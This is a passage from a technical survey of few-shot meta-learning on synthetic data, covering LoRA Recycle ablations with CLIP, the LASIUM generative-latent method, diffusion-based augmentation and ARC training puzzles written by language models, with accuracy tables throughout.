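| DeiT-Base | CIFAR-100 | 79.41 | 74.88 | 74.53 |

On CIFAR-10, students did far better with sparse images, perhaps because noisy backgrounds in the other images had disrupted training. On CIFAR-100, the two kinds of image worked about equally well. These results are weak evidence on whether inverted images can teach good features, because every student had already been trained on ImageNet and learned only a new last layer. Few-shot learning from small classifiers depends on learning the features themselves.

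LoRA Recycle tests the same idea in the few-shot setting. It drops patches during inversion and leaves them out when training the meta-LoRA. When it discarded 75% of them according to first-layer attention, 1-shot accuracy on CIFAR-FS was 83.62%, compared with 89.70% when it used a mask based on the last layer. Early layers have not yet combined the patches into objects, so their attention is a poor guide to which patches belong to one.

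### Which limits return at this scale?

Experiments that remove or replace parts of LoRA Recycle show which problems seen with small classifiers remain in large models. The table gives accuracies (%) on CIFAR-FS with CLIP's ViT-B.

| What learned from the LoRAs' images | 1-shot | 5-shot |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (frozen CLIP) | 78.06 | 94.09 |
| One LoRA, by ordinary supervised training on all images together | 78.22 | 94.56 |
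| Meta-LoRA, without interpolated tasks | 87.97 | 96.81 |
| Meta-LoRA, full method | 89.69 | 97.05 |
| Meta-LoRA in the last six of 12 layers only | 90.40 | 96.10 |
| All of CLIP's weights | 88.40 | 95.73 |
| Meta-LoRA trained on the original photographs | 91.21 | 98.93 |

The gap between training on synthetic and real images is much smaller than it was for small classifiers. Synthetic images lower LoRA Recycle's accuracy by 1.5 points with one shot and 1.9 with five, compared with about nine points for TDFML on the same dataset. The gap is smaller because the large model already has features that suit photographs, and the synthetic images only have to adjust them. With accuracies this high, however, even a small gap can mean many more errors. The learner trained on synthetic images gets 2.95% of the 5-shot queries wrong, nearly three times the 1.07% for the one trained on photographs.

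Training across tasks is essential for CLIP, as it was for small classifiers. Ordinary supervised training on all the inverted images together barely improved on CLIP without further training, while meta-training on the same kind of images raised one-shot accuracy by ten points or more.

Interpolated tasks help less than they did in TDFML. With 100 LoRAs, they added only 1.7 points with one shot and 0.2 with five. This is probably because the network is frozen, and a meta-LoRA with few parameters is less likely to overfit to a small set of tasks.

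Training all of CLIP's weights did worse than training the add-on, by about 1.3 points in each setting, which Hu and colleagues suggest is because it distorts the original features. Fifty and colleagues found much larger damage with real training images. They trained ProtoNet on few-shot tasks from four datasets, with CLIP's image encoder either frozen or trained too. On 5-way 1-shot tasks from CUB, accuracy was 87.0% with the encoder frozen and 59.4% with it trained. On aircraft photographs, the scores were 62.4% and 37.9%. On miniImageNet, which resembles one of the training datasets, training the encoder instead raised accuracy from 85.3% to 92.1%. Forgetting is thus a problem for large models too, but they lose general knowledge from before meta-training, and freezing most of the weights prevents this.

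The choice of learner can also matter more than it did with small classifiers. Fifty and colleagues' own method, CAML, feeds the features of the support images, their labels and the query image into a transformer together, much as a language model takes examples in its prompt. Trained on real tasks, it scored 70.8% on 1-shot CIFAR-FS tasks, 13 points more than classifying by class averages of the same frozen features. Hu and colleagues trained CAML on images inverted from LoRAs. In their set-up with 32-pixel patches it scored 78.02%, about two points above frozen CLIP and nine below LoRA Recycle. Synthetic images may work poorly for training a new transformer from scratch even when they can adjust an existing one.

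### Making classes with an image generator

Inversion is necessary only because a classifier cannot produce images. A generative model can, so an experimenter can use one to create tasks directly. The difficulty is then labelling: a generator trained on unlabelled photographs produces plausible pictures, but they come without labels showing which ones belong to the same class.

Khodadadeh, Zehtabian and colleagues (2020), in *Unsupervised Meta-Learning through Latent-Space Interpolation in Generative Models*, solve this with distances between the generator's inputs. A generator turns a random vector, called a latent vector, into an image, and nearby vectors usually give similar images. Their method, LASIUM, builds an N-way task in three steps:

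1. Draw N latent vectors, the anchors, and draw again if any two are too close together. Each anchor stands for a class.
2. Make further vectors near each anchor.
3. Generate an image from every vector. The images from one anchor's group share a label, and the method splits them into a support set and a query set.

They tried three ways to carry out the second step. LASIUM-N adds random noise to the anchor. LASIUM-RO moves the anchor z part of the way towards a random other vector v:

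$$z' = z + \alpha\,(v - z)$$

LASIUM-OC moves a class's anchor towards the anchor of another class in the same task, which should put images near the boundary between classes. It uses the same formula as task mixup, but to vary the images within a class rather than to create a new class.

The amount of variation has to be right. Suppose the latent vectors have d independent dimensions with variance 1, and LASIUM-N adds noise with variance σ². Two images of the same class then have latent vectors about √(2σ²d) apart, while images of different classes are about √(2(1 + σ²)d) apart. The ratio of these distances is

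$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{1+\sigma^2}}$$

which is 0.58 for σ² = 0.5, 0.71 for σ² = 1 and 0.82 for σ² = 2. As it approaches 1, the classes stop being distinct. In a short test on Omniglot's handwritten characters with MAML as the learner, accuracy fell from 77.16% to 71.10% to 63.18% over these three settings. Too little variation would have the opposite fault, since the query images would be near copies of the support images.

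LASIUM-OC, which should make the hardest tasks, scored lower than LASIUM-RO in the same test (74.70% against 77.62% with α at 0.2), so harder synthetic tasks did not help here. TDFML's adversarial term likewise helped only a little.

Khodadadeh and colleagues tested the method on Omniglot, CelebA (identifying which of five people is in a photograph) and miniImageNet, using a small four-block network. The figures are accuracies (%) on 5-way tasks.

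| Training | Omniglot, 1-shot | Omniglot, 5-shot | CelebA, 1-shot | CelebA, 5-shot | miniImageNet, 1-shot | miniImageNet, 5-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch on each task | 51.64 | 71.44 | 34.69 | 66.50 | 27.59 | 38.48 |
| LASIUM with MAML | 83.26 | 95.29 | 43.88 | 66.98 | 40.19 | 54.56 |
| LASIUM with ProtoNet | 80.15 | 91.10 | 44.39 | 60.83 | 40.05 | 52.53 |
| Real labelled tasks, MAML | 94.46 | 98.83 | 85.46 | 94.98 | 46.81 | 62.13 |
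| Real labelled tasks, ProtoNet | 98.35 | 99.58 | 84.17 | 90.84 | 46.56 | 62.29 |

On miniImageNet, LASIUM comes within seven or eight points of MAML trained on real labelled tasks, whereas TDFML's ProtoNet fell short of real data by ten and 18 points. LASIUM also scores four to six points higher than *Task Groupings Regularization*, whose results are among the best from inverted classifiers. Generated images may be better training material than inverted ones, but LASIUM's generator probably had an advantage that the inversion methods don't have. The generator was BigBiGAN, a large model that DeepMind trained on ImageNet. miniImageNet's test classes also come from ImageNet, so BigBiGAN had probably learned from unlabelled photographs of them.

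The results on faces are much worse. LASIUM trails real data by about 41 points with one shot, and with five shots it does no better than training from scratch. A generator can easily vary the lighting in a portrait, but a small step in its latent space may also change who the person is. A learner trained on images generated this way would learn to recognise similar-looking faces rather than tell individuals apart.

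ProtoNet was usually slightly ahead with inverted classifiers, but with LASIUM, MAML beats it by two to six points on 5-shot tasks in all three datasets, and by 7.7 points on 50-shot miniImageNet tasks. With real training data, MAML's lead on those 50-shot tasks is only 3.5 points. MAML may do better with synthetic data because it adjusts all its layers to the real support images, for 50 steps in these tests, and so can correct features that it learned from synthetic ones. ANIL, the gradient-based learner in the TDFML experiments, could not do this. However, both LASIUM learners trained on 1-shot tasks, which may put ProtoNet at a disadvantage when it has more examples at test time.

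Later methods outperformed LASIUM. Meta-GMVAE trains a generative model whose latent space is a mixture of several clusters and treats each cluster as a class. In a re-run reported in *CMVAE* (2023), it scored 58.05% with one shot and 71.95% with five on the CelebA tasks, compared with at most 44.39% and 66.98% for LASIUM.

### Diffusion models

Most recent image generators are diffusion models, which start from noise and remove it step by step. Most few-shot work with them starts from real images. In *Meta-DM*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2023; a different group from the designers of PURER and TDFML) add some noise to each training photograph and have a diffusion model restore it. A little noise produces a variation that keeps the original label, but more noise makes the image drift away from the class. The method puts these images in an extra class so that the learner can tell more precisely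 where the real class ends.

Adding these images to ProtoNet's real training tasks gave 59.30% accuracy on 1-shot miniImageNet tasks and 72.28% on 5-shot tasks, compared with 49.42% and 68.20% in the original ProtoNet paper. The baseline figures are six years older, so differences in training could account for part of the ten-point 1-shot gain. On tieredImageNet the gains were only 1.4 and 2.9 points. Networks with good pre-trained features also gained little. For P>M>F, a method that meta-trains a pre-trained network and then fine-tunes it, Meta-DM raised 1-shot accuracy on miniImageNet from 79.2% to 81.05% with a ResNet-50 and from 95.3% to 95.65% with a ViT-B.

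Text-to-image models such as Stable Diffusion make it possible to skip meta-learning and generate pictures for the new task itself. *DataDream* (2024) fine-tunes Stable Diffusion with LoRA on a few real photographs of each class, then trains a classifier on the images it generates. It beat earlier methods on seven of ten datasets and matched them on the other three. In some cases, a classifier trained only on the generated images beat one trained only on the real ones. *Beyond Objects* (2025) uses five or ten real photographs per class to generate 100 synthetic ones. On datasets of aircraft, cars and birds, this improved on training with the real photographs alone by 6.36% to 34.54%.

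These methods need new fine-tuning and generation for every task, and they are limited by what the generator learned in pre-training. *Beyond Objects* identifies aircraft as the subject Stable Diffusion learned least about, because a method that relies mostly on the unadapted generator did very poorly on them. The same problem might arise with photographs of five new beetle species.

Better image generators have not closed the gap with real photographs either. *StableRep* (2023) compares CLIP models trained on real captioned images with ones trained on images generated from text. With captions from the CC12M collection, average few-shot accuracy across ten datasets was 86.7% for real images and 83.7% for synthetic ones. The gap was 14 points on CIFAR-10 (77.5% and 63.1%) and nearly nine on CIFAR-100. This may be because training on sharp, detailed pictures prepares a model poorly for small,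 blurry ones. *StableRep*'s own training method, which treats several pictures generated from the same caption as examples of the same thing, did better than CLIP trained on synthetic images on most of the datasets.

### Puzzles written by language models

Language models can write whole few-shot tasks, including the rule that determines the answers. The best-known example involves the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a benchmark of visual puzzles that François Chollet introduced in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids in which the same hidden rule turns the first grid into the second, and the solver must apply that rule to a new grid. The pairs serve as the support set and the new grid as the query set.

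Wen-Ding Li and colleagues (2024), in *Combining Induction and Transduction for Abstract Reasoning*, trained solvers on puzzles of this kind. They started with handwritten Python programs, each of which described a rule in words, generated random input grids and transformed them into outputs. Language models then recombined the descriptions into new rules and wrote the code for them. The researchers discarded programs that failed to run properly and used the rest to produce as many input-output pairs as each puzzle needed.

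Two kinds of solver were trained on the same puzzles. One writes a program that reproduces the example pairs, and the other predicts the output grid directly. The program-writing solver did better on puzzles that need exact computation or combine several ideas, while the direct solver did better on those that depend on vaguer visual impressions. Together they approached average human accuracy on ARC's public evaluation puzzles. Accuracy kept rising as the number of generated puzzles grew, but adding more handwritten programs soon stopped helping.

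The winners of the 2025 ARC Prize, a team from Nvidia, also used large language models to write training puzzles for a much smaller model. They then trained the small model further on each test puzzle's examples, which resembles MAML's inner loop at a far larger scale.

Tasks made from programs avoid two weaknesses of inverted classifiers. Their answers follow exactly from the stated rule, so wrong labels are much less of a problem, and a new program can introduce a rule that no earlier one contained, whereas recombined classes always come from the existing pool. However, the training tasks still differ from the test tasks. A program that runs without errors may describe a rule that no person would think of, or one too simple to teach a solver anything, and running it doesn't show how closely it resembles the test puzzles.
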